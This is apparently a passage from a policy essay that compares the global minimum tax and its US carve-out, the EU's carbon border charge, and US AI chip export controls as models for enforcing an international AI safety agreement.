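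Cui also doubts that L needs to react to A and B. A and B tax the group's local business more heavily instead of taxing the profit in L directly. They could always have done this, and the group may respond by leaving. Suppose the group invests only where it can earn at least 10 percent. A project in L returns 9 percent plus a tax break worth 1 percent, and a project in A returns exactly 10 percent. If A charges the group for L's tax break, the group can keep the project in L and move its investment from A to a country without the rule.

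A's charge can therefore change L's behaviour only if the group's business is profitable enough to stay in both countries. Cui considers this unusual, because L would then have been giving a tax break to a company that did not need one, but it may be fairly common. Cui acknowledges in a note that governments find it hard to limit tax breaks to investments that would otherwise go elsewhere. A low rate for everyone also benefits companies that would have come anyway.

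Ireland's forecasts suggest that a good deal of profit is of this kind. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that the government expects the higher 15 percent rate on large companies to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term. Forecasts this large imply that the government expects those companies to stay.

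### Which countries adopted which tax

At the beginning of 2024, 25 countries had final laws in force for all or part of the global minimum tax, 21 of them in Europe, according to a tracker by the accounting firm PwC that Cui cites. Most countries with plans intended to adopt all three taxes, as the EU directive generally requires. Cui lists the exceptions:

| Plans at the start of 2024 | Domestic top-up tax | Income inclusion rule | Undertaxed profits rule |
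|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, Colombia, Gibraltar, Slovakia, Switzerland | Yes | No | No |
| Guernsey, Isle of Man, Jersey, Malaysia, Singapore, United Kingdom, Vietnam | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan, Thailand | No | Yes | No |
| New Zealand, South Korea, Spain | No | Yes | Yes |

Fourteen of these 17 jurisdictions had left out the undertaxed profits rule, at least for now. Trager and colleagues feared the same free-rider problem in the enforcement of AI trade bans. A domestic top-up tax raises money from profits at home, while the undertaxed profits rule raises a share of the tax on profits elsewhere and may cause a dispute with the parent company's home government. A country that omits the rule can still rely on others to enforce the minimum.

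Low-tax countries changed their policies, and some gave the backstop as their reason. Switzerland proposed amending its constitution to introduce the tax. Cui writes that Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong all made clear that they would introduce a domestic top-up tax only because it would reduce what companies owed elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates has had a domestic top-up tax since 2025 and issued a further regulation in August 2026, according to The National's *UAE issues new regulation for top-up tax on large corporations* (2026).

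These cases support Mason but do not refute Cui, who also expects low-tax countries to respond to the income inclusion rule this way. Cui thinks the taxes may be temporary. Announcing them early may even be a tactic to deter parent countries from adopting their own rule, by warning them that they would collect very little.

The countries where multinationals have their headquarters are a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan chose the income inclusion rule despite the cost Cui calculates, and Cui accepts that such governments may have had aims other than national income. The United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were still outside the minimum tax in early 2024.

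Some of these countries have since begun to implement the tax. *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax* (Cakra and Nugroho, 2026) describes new Indonesian procedures for registration, filing and enforcement. Brazil and South Africa have introduced domestic top-up taxes. The system has survived, and it has spread further than Cui's analysis would suggest. Cui was more accurate about the United States, which threatened retaliation, a response Cui had named as an alternative to adopting the tax.

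### How the United States got out

The Biden administration was a leading sponsor of the global minimum tax in 2021. Cui recounts that in July 2023 a Treasury official told Congress the United States had supported the undertaxed profits rule mainly because it would punish China for not adopting the income inclusion rule. But the same rule could apply to American groups, and Congress never passed the minimum tax. House Republicans had introduced a bill in May 2023 that threatened to retaliate against foreign taxes they considered extraterritorial and discriminatory.

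President Trump disowned the agreement when he took office in January 2025. The tax committees in Congress then proposed section 899, known as the "revenge tax". *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Package* (Odintz, Granwell and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tax increase on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American groups. Under the version the House passed, the increase would have grown by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points.

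The undertaxed profits rule charges a particular multinational group for a particular tax shortfall. Section 899, the threatened US response, was much broader because it would have raised taxes on investors from a whole country, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute. A government could therefore lose more through its investors than it would collect from American groups.

On 28 June 2025 the G7 countries announced an understanding that would exempt American groups. The other G7 members, including some of the tax's most committed adopters such as Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan, agreed to give up two of their three ways of taxing these groups. In return, Congress dropped section 899, which had not yet become law.

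Turning this into detailed rules took another six months. On 5 January 2026, OECD (2026) announced that the 147 members of the negotiating forum had agreed on what it called a side-by-side arrangement. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, a group with an American parent can choose to have its top-up under the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule set to zero, for profits both at home and abroad. The original rules still apply to 2024 and 2025.

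The exemption depends on where a group's ultimate parent is. A German group that owns a factory in Ohio can still owe a top-up on its American profits, while an American competitor next door is exempt.

Formally, the carve-out is open to any country with a suitable tax system. The main conditions are a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent, a minimum tax of at least 15 percent on a substantial part of large groups' domestic income, and a comprehensive tax on companies' foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that groups will pay less than 15 percent on either their domestic or their foreign profits. In January 2026 the United States was the only country listed as qualifying.

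The condition on foreign profits is looser than the global minimum tax it replaces. The tax applies separately in each country, but the condition applies to a group's foreign profits as a whole, so high taxes in one country can offset very low taxes in another. L. Odintz and colleagues put the effective American rate on foreign profits at roughly 12.6 percent.

The United States might likewise ask members of an AI agreement to accept its own safety rules as equivalent to theirs. Members would have to judge whether the rules were equivalent while under threat of US retaliation. The United States has made similar threats over European technology rules. If members misjudged a dangerous model, the mistake might be impossible to correct, whereas governments that lose revenue through a mistaken judgement about tax can try to recover it later.

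### What is left of the backstop

Domestic top-up taxes still apply to everyone. If L has one, it collects the €9 million from an American group's subsidiary as before. If L has none, no other country can collect the top-up under the global rules, although the American tax on foreign profits may recover part of it. L can therefore once again use a low rate to attract American groups, which the undertaxed profits rule was supposed to make pointless.

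Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* argues that the system now relies on countries choosing to introduce domestic top-up taxes, just as their reasons for doing so may have weakened. This is fair, but low-tax countries still have some reason to keep those they already have.

L cannot exempt only American groups, because its domestic tax has priority over other countries' taxes only if it applies to all groups without discrimination. If L made an exception for Americans, it would risk losing that priority, and Germany and Japan could again collect top-ups on the profits of their own groups' subsidiaries in L. Members have also promised to credit these taxes on the same terms as other foreign income taxes, so part of what L charges an American subsidiary may reduce the group's tax bill in the United States.

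At least one country, Saudi Arabia, has decided to join since the carve-out. It will charge a 15 percent domestic top-up tax from January 2027 (Ata 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*). One decision is weak evidence of a general trend, and an oil exporter may care less than other low-tax countries about attracting foreign companies with its tax rate.

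The January package also made the minimum easier to avoid for groups of every nationality. A group may now count certain tax incentives that reward spending or physical production as taxes paid, up to a limit. One form of the limit is 5.5 percent of payroll or of yearly depreciation on tangible assets, whichever is larger. With the €80 million payroll in the example, L could give the subsidiary €4.4 million of such incentives. The subsidiary's tax rate would then count as 9.4 percent instead of 5 percent, and the top-up would fall from €9 million to about €5 million.

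Governments began looking for such substitutes before the package. Cui noted in 2024 that the rules already allowed accelerated depreciation and some tax credits, and that rich countries could probably afford direct subsidies more easily than poor ones. Countries that used to compete through tax rates can compete through these measures instead.

### Objections, a review and a court case

Other members worried mainly that American groups would now compete on better terms than everyone else's. To address this, the package requires members to complete a review, or stocktake, by 2029. They will look for competitive imbalances between groups, companies that move their headquarters to escape the tax, and profits building up in low-tax countries that have no domestic top-up tax.

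Members have committed to act if the reviewers find substantial risks, but the package does not specify how. This is much weaker than the original arrangement, under which another country could collect the shortfall without new negotiation. Any remedy would have to come from a forum that includes the United States. The reviewers may also have little evidence, since Odintz and colleagues expect them to have only three years of tax returns, with the carve-out in effect for only one of those years.

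Developing countries have a broader complaint. Dagan argued in 2023 that the OECD had controlled the agenda, so the deal served OECD members, and that developing countries would lose some of their ability to compete through taxes. Because the design discourages countries from leaving, it could also lock them into rules that others later change to their disadvantage. The American carve-out strengthens this argument, because few developing countries could have threatened foreign investors on the scale of section 899, and all of them remain subject to the full rules unless they qualify for an exemption.

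The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, an American business group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian version of the undertaxed profits rule. In July 2025 that court referred questions about the rule's validity to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The referral also put other member states' versions at risk, because they come from the same directive.

The legal difficulty is that a country can charge a local subsidiary because of profits that a sister company earned elsewhere, even if the subsidiary had no part in earning them. Cui thinks the model law supports a modest reading, in which the country only taxes business within its own borders more heavily. But supporters of the rule often write as if the country were taxing the foreign profit. Cui asks what would then stop the country where that profit was earned, or any other, from inventing similar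 taxes on profits in the first country. The OECD's negotiators designed the rule to be compatible with standard tax treaties, as the OECD restated in January 2026. An AI regulator that penalised a developer's local office over an untested model abroad could expect a similar challenge.

Governments still had to write the carve-out into their own laws. The European Commission said in a notice on 12 January 2026 that member states could apply it under an existing article of the directive, which avoided another unanimous vote. Wolters Kluwer considers it an open question whether the article is a sufficient legal basis. The British government promised to legislate in its next Finance Bill, effective from the start of 2026, according to the tax-news service Regfollower. Odintz and colleagues warn that section 899 could come back if countries fail to implement the exemption.

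By late 2026 the minimum tax was still spreading among low-tax countries, but the largest holdout had secured an exemption from both secondary rules. Other countries can apply for the same status in 2027 or 2028. Wolters Kluwer names China, India and Brazil as likely candidates. Each successful application would leave fewer multinationals subject to the undertaxed profits rule.

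## The European Union's carbon charge on imports

The undertaxed profits rule can reach a multinational only through its staff and assets in an adopting country. The European Union's carbon charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), applies to goods when they enter the EU, so it can affect a steelmaker that has no office or employee in Europe. Since 1 January 2026, companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen or electricity into the EU have owed a fee for the greenhouse gases emitted in producing them. The fee falls if the producer has already paid for those emissions at home.

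Factories inside the EU have paid for their emissions since 2005 through an emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and makes each firm hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits. Legislators worried about carbon leakage, in which production and its emissions move to countries without such a cost, so they gave heavy industry most of its allowances free. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2024) reports that researchers have found essentially no carbon leakage so far, perhaps because of those free allowances. But a firm that gets its allowances free has less reason to cut emissions, and emissions from EU heavy industry have not fallen much since 1990. The charge on imports allows the EU to phase out the free allowances, which it plans to finish doing in 2034.

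### From emissions to certificates

Importers first need authorisation from a national authority. Each year they declare how much of each covered product they brought in and its embedded emissions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) defines these as the emissions from making the product and from generating the electricity used to make it. So far, the charge on steel and aluminium excludes the emissions from electricity. The foreign plant measures its emissions, and an accredited verifier checks the figures.

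The importer must then buy and hand in one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. The certificate price is the average price at the EU's own allowance auctions, calculated quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027, according to *CBAM Certificates* by Ireland's EPA. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 in the second, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*.

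When a plant can't or won't supply verified emissions data, its importers use a default value, an official estimate of the emissions for that product. If the default were the average for the producing country, every plant dirtier than average would benefit from withholding its data. The EU therefore adds a mark-up, which it is phasing in, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. Small exporters may still prefer the default. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that for flat steel the default can be cheaper than measuring and verifying emissions when a Chinese firm exports less than about 550 tonnes a year.

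An AI regulator would also need a default assumption about the safety of models whose developers refuse to share test results. If it assumed these models were about as safe as average, the developers with the worst results would be the ones to refuse.

Sales of certificates for 2026 imports begin on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The first declarations and certificates are due on 30 September 2027, and the penalty for a shortfall is €100 per tonne, according to Mondaq. By December 2026, importers had run up eleven months of liabilities without paying anything, so the evidence so far shows how other countries respond to an expected charge.

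### The charge on a shipment of steel

While EU steelmakers still get free allowances, the EU can't fairly charge importers for every tonne. It subtracts what an EU producer would have received free. EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives the formula, which before any deduction for a foreign carbon price is:

charge per tonne of steel = (embedded emissions − benchmark × free share) × certificate price

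The benchmark is the level of emissions per tonne of steel that the EU uses to set free allowances. The free share is the part of the benchmark for which EU producers still receive free allowances. It falls from 97.5 percent in 2026 to zero in 2034.

Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel from a plant that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Take a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes and a certificate price of €75, and hold both constant to keep the example simple. In 2026 the importer owes:

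(2 − 1.4 × 0.975) × €75 × 1,000 = €47,625

A cleaner plant that emits exactly the benchmark amount would cost its importer very little at first.

| Year | Free share | Charge, plant emitting 2 tonnes | Charge, plant emitting 1.4 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €47,625 | €2,625 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €95,925 | €50,925 |
| 2034 | 0% | €150,000 | €105,000 |

Carbon Brief's figure for the first year's obligation, 2.5 percent of a product's emissions, is right for the cleaner plant, but the importer of the dirtier steel pays for almost 32 percent. The free allowances are the same for both plants, so the charge differs by €45,000 every year. Exporters therefore get the full reward for being cleaner from the start, even though most of the cost comes later.

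### Why the exporting country may want to collect the money

Suppose it is 2034 and the dirtier plant's home country charges €30 for every tonne of carbon dioxide, with no free allowances. The plant has paid its own government €60,000 for the emissions in this shipment. That equals the price of 800 certificates at €75 each, so the importer has to buy only 1,200 of the 2,000 and pays the EU €90,000. The total charge on the shipment is still €150,000, but €60,000 of it goes to the exporting country's treasury instead of the EU.

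The deduction makes the charge work much like a secondary rule, since the EU collects only what the exporting country has left uncollected. But exporting countries have less incentive to price carbon themselves than low-tax countries had to raise their taxes under the minimum tax. A low-tax country could tax a multinational without raising the group's total bill, whereas a carbon price raises a steelmaker's bill because it also applies to steel that never goes to Europe. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that, under the final rules, a foreign carbon price can be deducted only if it binds producers and covers goods sold at home as well as exports.

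*Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026) cites an estimate that goods exported to the EU commonly account for only 1 to 6 percent of a country's output. If the 1,000 tonnes are 5 percent of the plant's production, the plant makes 20,000 tonnes of steel and emits 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Before its government introduced a carbon price, the only charge was the €150,000 owed to the EU. With the carbon price, the plant pays €1.2 million at home and its importer still pays the EU €90,000. The government may welcome the revenue, but the plant's owners have a strong reason to lobby against the carbon price.

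Governments can reduce what their plants pay by handing out free allowances, as the EU did for two decades. But the EU deducts only a carbon price "effectively paid" from its import charge, so free allowances, refunds and exemptions don't count. If the plant in the example got 95 percent of its allowances free, it would pay its government €3,000 for this shipment, and the importer's deduction would be 40 certificates instead of 800.

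Fischer and Mehling suggest a way around the problem. A country could set a high carbon price, give free allowances to plants that serve the home market and make exporters pay in full. The draft rules of May 2026 seemed to allow this, since they assessed free allowances plant by plant. The exporters' payments would stay in the country. The other plants would still have some reason to cut emissions, because they could sell unused allowances, but their average costs would stay low. Fischer and Mehling themselves say that average costs determine whether foreign producers can undercut European ones in other markets, so some leakage would probably remain.

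### Has carbon pricing spread?

From 2019, when the EU announced the charge, to August 2025, the number of carbon taxes and trading systems outside the EU rose from 32 to 57, according to World Bank figures that Fischer and Mehling cite. The timing is consistent with EU influence, but we can't tell from the count how many of the new systems the EU caused. The count also gives a province's tax the same weight as a national one. China's carbon market began with power stations and is expanding to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the EU's charge covers. But Chinese officials had named steel, building materials and non-ferrous metals as future sectors in 2016, three years before the EU announced its charge.

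Comparisons between countries are more useful. Fischer and Mehling cite Bahí and colleagues (2026), who found that countries with more trade exposed to the charge were significantly more likely to announce or adopt a carbon price. This is decent evidence of an effect, but the study counts an announcement as a response even if nothing follows. Several of the most exposed countries are also neighbours that hope to join the EU, which would require them to adopt its carbon market anyway.

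Turkey is probably the clearest case of a country making climate policy in response to the charge. Oral (2026), in *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, ranks it second by tonnage among exporters of covered goods to the EU. In July 2021, the month the European Commission formally proposed the charge, the Turkish government published an action plan whose first heading was carbon border measures. Four years later, Turkey's parliament passed a climate law providing for an emissions trading system. Fischer and Mehling write that several other major emitters have named the EU charge as a main driver of their policies.

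Resources for the Future, an American research organisation quoted by Carbon Brief, points out that the charge gives politicians "both impetus and a scapegoat". A minister who wants a carbon price for other reasons can tell angry steelmakers that they would otherwise have to pay Brussels. In that case the charge still helps the policy to pass, but officials who credit the charge for the policy exaggerate its effect.

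The poorest countries have mostly not responded to the charge. At the end of 2023 the Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that no low-income country was even considering a carbon price, while 11 percent of lower-middle-income countries were.

Brazil, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam have all introduced carbon pricing or are preparing to. But according to Fischer and Mehling, producers in such systems pay an average price well below the EU's, and in some cases close to zero, because of free allowances and other concessions. India's scheme, for example, gives each plant a target for emissions per unit of output, and a plant that meets its target pays nothing. Neder expects the deductions for China's carbon price to be very small, since Chinese firms get most of their allowances free.

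The systems may still matter later, because a government that can already measure emissions can gradually withdraw free allowances, as the EU is doing. Fischer and Mehling cite an estimate that those five countries' plans, together with China's expansion, could bring a further 12.5 percent of world emissions under a carbon price. So far, though, the EU charge seems to have been much more effective at getting governments to set up carbon markets than at getting them to charge emitters.

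AI rules could easily have a similar gap. A holdout might pass a testing law to satisfy its trading partners, then set the threshold so high that none of its developers had to run a test. Members could follow the EU and give credit only for tests that took place and have independently certified records. The EU requires such certification for carbon payments, but an invoice is much easier to certify than the quality of a safety test.

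### Clean steel for Europe, dirty steel for everyone else

The charge's direct effect on world emissions is small. The goods it covers account for between 0.15 and 0.6 percent of global emissions, according to estimates that Fischer and Mehling cite. In 2021 the Commission calculated that the charge would cut worldwide emissions from the affected industries by 0.4 percent by 2030. The Asian Development Bank estimated that it would cut total global emissions by less than 0.2 percent, even at a carbon price of €100.

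Part of the reason is that exporters can redirect their goods without changing how they make them, which is known as resource shuffling. Suppose a country has one clean steel plant and nine dirty ones, and sells a tenth of its steel to Europe. If the clean plant fills all the European orders and the other nine serve everyone else, the EU collects very little and total emissions stay the same.

According to Neder, China exported 11.2 million tonnes of covered goods to the EU in 2025. If those goods had the average emissions of Chinese industry, importers would owe about €1,385 million a year once the charge is fully in force in 2034. If China sent its cleanest products instead, they would owe €303 million, 78 percent less. Chinese exporters might even make a net gain of €147 million, because withdrawing free allowances should raise prices in the EU and they would earn more on each sale.

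This would take little reorganisation. Europe buys only 0.8 percent of China's flat steel. A single low-carbon plant in Zhanjiang, owned by the state steelmaker Baowu, could supply almost all of what Europe buys if the plant mixed in 50 percent scrap. Neder presents this as a sensible way for Chinese firms to reduce their costs, and it is sensible for the firms. It also gives them some reason to build clean plants, but only about as many as Europe's orders require.

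Shuffling would be even easier for AI developers than for steelmakers, who need a second plant to do it. A company could offer members a carefully tested model and keep using a stronger, untested one at home, or sell it in countries that don't require tests. A condition that covers only the model sold to members would not prevent this, so members would have to ask about all of a developer's models, including those it uses internally. They would have to rely on the developer, or the holdout's regulator, to answer honestly.

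Exporters could also use scrap to understate their emissions. Producers could treat metal offcuts as emission-free even when they came straight from the factory floor, so new steel or aluminium made from them looked cleaner than it was. ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, reported that the Commission had proposed to close this loophole by bringing such scrap into the scheme.

The original list covered raw steel and some simple products, but not most goods made from them. At €75 a certificate, steel from the dirtier plant in the example would eventually carry a charge of €150 per tonne. A European firm that used 200 kilograms of it in a storage rack would pay an extra €30, while a firm that made the same rack abroad and shipped it to Europe would pay no charge. The charge might then lead the European firm to move its factory abroad, causing the leakage it was supposed to prevent.

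On 1 December 2026, negotiators for EU member governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028. This would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). A product qualifies if carbon makes up at least 5 percent of its cost, imports supply at least 10 percent of the EU market, and its production causes at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions.

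Bargaining as well as calculation determined the length of the list. Silva (2026) reports in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* that the Commission had proposed about 180 products and Parliament 457. Any list leaves out the next product down the supply chain. Trager and colleagues' plan to bar every product that depends on uncertified AI would avoid this problem in principle, but the EU's criteria are more practical. A rule for AI could similarly cover products in which the model accounts for a large part of the value, and exclude those that use a model only to answer customer emails.

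### Penalising all of a holdout's trade

A charge matched to a shipment's emissions can be fair and still put little pressure on the exporting country. Suppose a country sells €10 billion of goods a year to the EU, of which €200 million is steel. A carbon charge worth 10 percent of the steel's price would bring in €20 million, while a 3 percent tariff on all the goods would bring in €300 million. The tariff is fifteen times larger, so it would put more pressure on the country to change its policy, but most of the exporters paying it would have nothing to do with steel.

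Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, studied a group of countries that would each charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions. All members would put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. Nordhaus's economic model divided the world into 15 regions. Each region compared the cost of joining, which meant cutting its emissions until further cuts would cost more than paying the agreed price, with the cost of facing the tariff. Nordhaus then looked for stable clubs, which no member would want to leave and no outsider would want to join.

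Without a tariff, the only stable outcome was for countries to do very little, which is the free-rider problem. With a carbon price of $25 per tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50 the tariff had to be higher, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff, the highest Nordhaus considered, could not sustain a large club. Nordhaus also looked at duties based on carbon content and thought they would do little to increase membership, because most of a country's emissions don't come from making exports.

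Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared the two approaches in a much more detailed model of trade, with many countries and industries connected by supply chains. They found that even the best possible carbon taxes at the border did very little to reduce global emissions. They then modeled border taxes as a penalty that a country could escape by joining the club and pricing carbon at home. The club achieved roughly a third to two thirds of the emissions cuts that full worldwide cooperation would bring, depending on which countries started it.

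Both studies therefore suggest that the EU chose the weaker of the two designs for recruiting other countries. If Bahí and colleagues are right, the actual charge has recruited somewhat better than those studies imply. One explanation is that governments were responding to the prospect of the charge covering more products, as well as to its current cost for goods such as steel. Some also wanted to keep the revenue at home.

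The club's main weakness is that countries could retaliate, which Nordhaus left out of his model. He proposed changing trade law to prohibit retaliatory tariffs. But the American threat that ended the undertaxed profits rule for US groups suggests that a powerful holdout would retaliate without first establishing that it was legal. A uniform tariff would also be harder to defend at the World Trade Organization than a charge that mirrors a domestic one, and even the EU's narrower charge faces a legal dispute there.

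The results at different carbon prices are perhaps the most instructive for AI. A modest tariff can persuade a country to accept a modest expense, such as paying for safety tests. It would be much less likely to persuade the United States or China to stop training their strongest models, as MIRI's draft treaty requires. A government that expected AI to decide its economic and military future would see stopping as a far greater sacrifice than a carbon price of $100 a tonne.

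### Exemptions and foreign demands

So far, the EU's carbon charge has had fewer exemptions for powerful countries than the minimum tax. A country's goods are fully exempt if the country belongs to the EU's carbon market or has fully linked its own market to it, and if its producers actually pay a comparable carbon price. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland qualify. Unlike the American exemption from the minimum tax, this one requires a carbon price as high as the EU's.

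The EU separately exempts electricity from neighbours whose power markets are too closely joined to its own for the charge to work. These countries have to commit to climate neutrality by 2050 and, by the start of 2030, run an emissions trading system for electricity with a price equal to the EU's. A country can lose the exemption if, for example, it gives public support to new power stations that emit more than 550 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. This is a useful model for a holdout that needs time to comply, because members give up revenue now in return for steps that have deadlines and can be checked.

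In October 2025, the EU exempted importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, though the exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. The Commission estimates that about 90 percent of importers no longer have to take part. It must adjust the threshold so that the exemption never covers more than 1 percent of embedded emissions. The exemption sacrifices little, because the harm from carbon depends on how much is emitted, and the smallest importers account for very little of it. An AI regulator could exempt small developers on similar grounds only if their models were also weak.

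The agreement of December 2026 adds a way to suspend the charge temporarily for particular goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Silva reports that Parliament had tried to remove this clause. The clause's effect will depend on how strictly the Commission interprets "unforeseen", since European farmers and manufacturers who buy covered goods will ask for help when prices rise.

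Foreign governments have focused much of their effort on the deduction. The Commission published draft rules for it in May 2026, after repeated delays. The draft would have counted carbon credits, which companies buy to finance emission cuts elsewhere, as part of a foreign carbon price if the exporting country's own system accepted them. International credits could cover at most 10 percent of emissions. Project developers had hoped for more and estimated that the charge could create demand for credits worth up to €3 billion a year. Fischer and Mehling warn that if exporters could buy credits just for the goods they send to Europe, governments would have little reason to price the rest of their industry's emissions.

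The draft listed general criteria and named no countries, according to Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM*. The final regulation, published in November, recognises the systems of Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others. This is a diplomatic gain for those governments, but Haas notes that the deduction still has to reflect what producers paid after free allowances. China's carbon market will therefore take very little off its exporters' bills.

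Poor countries have a stronger complaint than most. The 44 least developed countries have about 14 percent of the world's people and produced about 1.1 percent of its carbon dioxide in 2019, yet the draft let them claim a deduction only if they had a binding carbon price. Fischer and Mehling propose accepting a much lower carbon price from these countries as sufficient, for example €20 when certificates cost €80. Such an exemption would do little harm to the climate. An AI agreement could be similarly generous to countries with no frontier developers, provided that developers from elsewhere couldn't move there.

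India and South Africa have repeatedly objected to the EU acting alone, and the dispute resurfaced at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, according to Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). China has called the charge potentially discriminatory, and on the day it took full effect the Chinese commerce ministry complained that the default values for Chinese goods were unfairly high. India and China were building or expanding carbon markets at the same time, so their protests don't reliably predict whether they would comply.

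The United States exports few of the covered goods to Europe. It has no national carbon price to deduct from the charge and has instead asked for easier treatment. After American complaints about the burden on smaller firms, the Commission promised in a joint trade statement in August 2025 to work on additional flexibility in the charge. India wanted to guard against the United States getting better terms. In the trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026, it secured a promise that any flexibility the EU grants another country under the charge will also apply to India. An exemption for American steel would have little effect on the EU by itself, but it could therefore extend to India, a much larger exporter.

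## United States export controls on AI chips and models

The European Union's carbon charge applies only to goods that enter Europe, but the United States claims authority even over AI chips that may never enter its territory, such as those made in Taiwan for a buyer in Shanghai. Since October 2022 it has used that authority to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. An AI agreement that withheld chips from countries that do not join, as several treaty drafts propose, would probably rely on similar law. However, the American controls serve national security and set no safety condition, so they are better evidence of how well governments can withhold chips than of whether a country would adopt a safety minimum to regain access.

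### How an American rule applies in Taiwan

Export controls usually cover goods that leave a country, or foreign goods that contain enough of its parts. An AI chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts, so the United States relies on the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign item needs an American licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is itself such a product.

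Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC uses machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so if the chip exceeds the performance limit, TSMC needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it can deliver the chip. Although TSMC is outside American territory, Washington can punish a breach because TSMC could not run its factories for long without American machines, spare parts and software, and most of its largest customers are American.

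The United States used a version of this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and extended it to AI chips in 2022. The rule works unusually well for AI because few firms, mainly Nvidia and TSMC, design and make the chips.

Chipmaking equipment was harder to control because the United States needed the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan compete with or complement American toolmakers, and some of their machines depend little on American technology. If only American firms had stopped selling to China, Chinese factories could have bought some of the same tools elsewhere. The United States could have extended its own rule to cover the foreign firms, but that would have meant overruling two allies on how to regulate some of their most valuable exporters.

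Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export controls in 2023. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted both countries. Their exemption resembles the EU's carbon exemption for Switzerland, because in both cases a country avoids the rule by applying an equivalent one itself.

### How the rules changed

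BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections, and BIS extended the controls to those chips a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the new limits. Any rule with a numerical threshold gives companies a reason to design products that fall below it, and a safety law that applied above a certain amount of training compute would probably have the same problem.

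In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could not. Other countries could buy limited amounts, or more if their data centre operators met security requirements. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the intended recipients as those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". These mitigations mostly concerned theft and diversion, and did not require anybody to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The rule is still the closest the United States has come to offering the world chips in return for good conduct.

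The offer lasted four months. Chip companies and partner governments protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Any country that had begun tightening its security to qualify for more chips would have got nothing in return. Governments will be slower to change their laws for an AI agreement if they expect the next American president to withdraw the reward.

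Dropping the rule without a replacement also created confusion about older requirements. Quartz (2026) reported doubts over whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced Nvidia chips without the necessary licences. In May 2026, a year after dropping the rule, BIS issued guidance stating that these licences had been compulsory since 2023. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered buyers with a parent company in China.

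Policy on the H20 changed even faster. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of the chips by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require licences, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The department lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. The three-month ban was too short to change Chinese policy on AI, and smugglers sold an estimated $1 billion of chips while it lasted.

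In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules for a much stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions. The total performance of the chips sent to China must stay below half that of the chips sent to American customers, and the exports must not cause delays for American customers. The seller must show how its buyer will keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A laboratory in the United States must confirm each product's performance before export.

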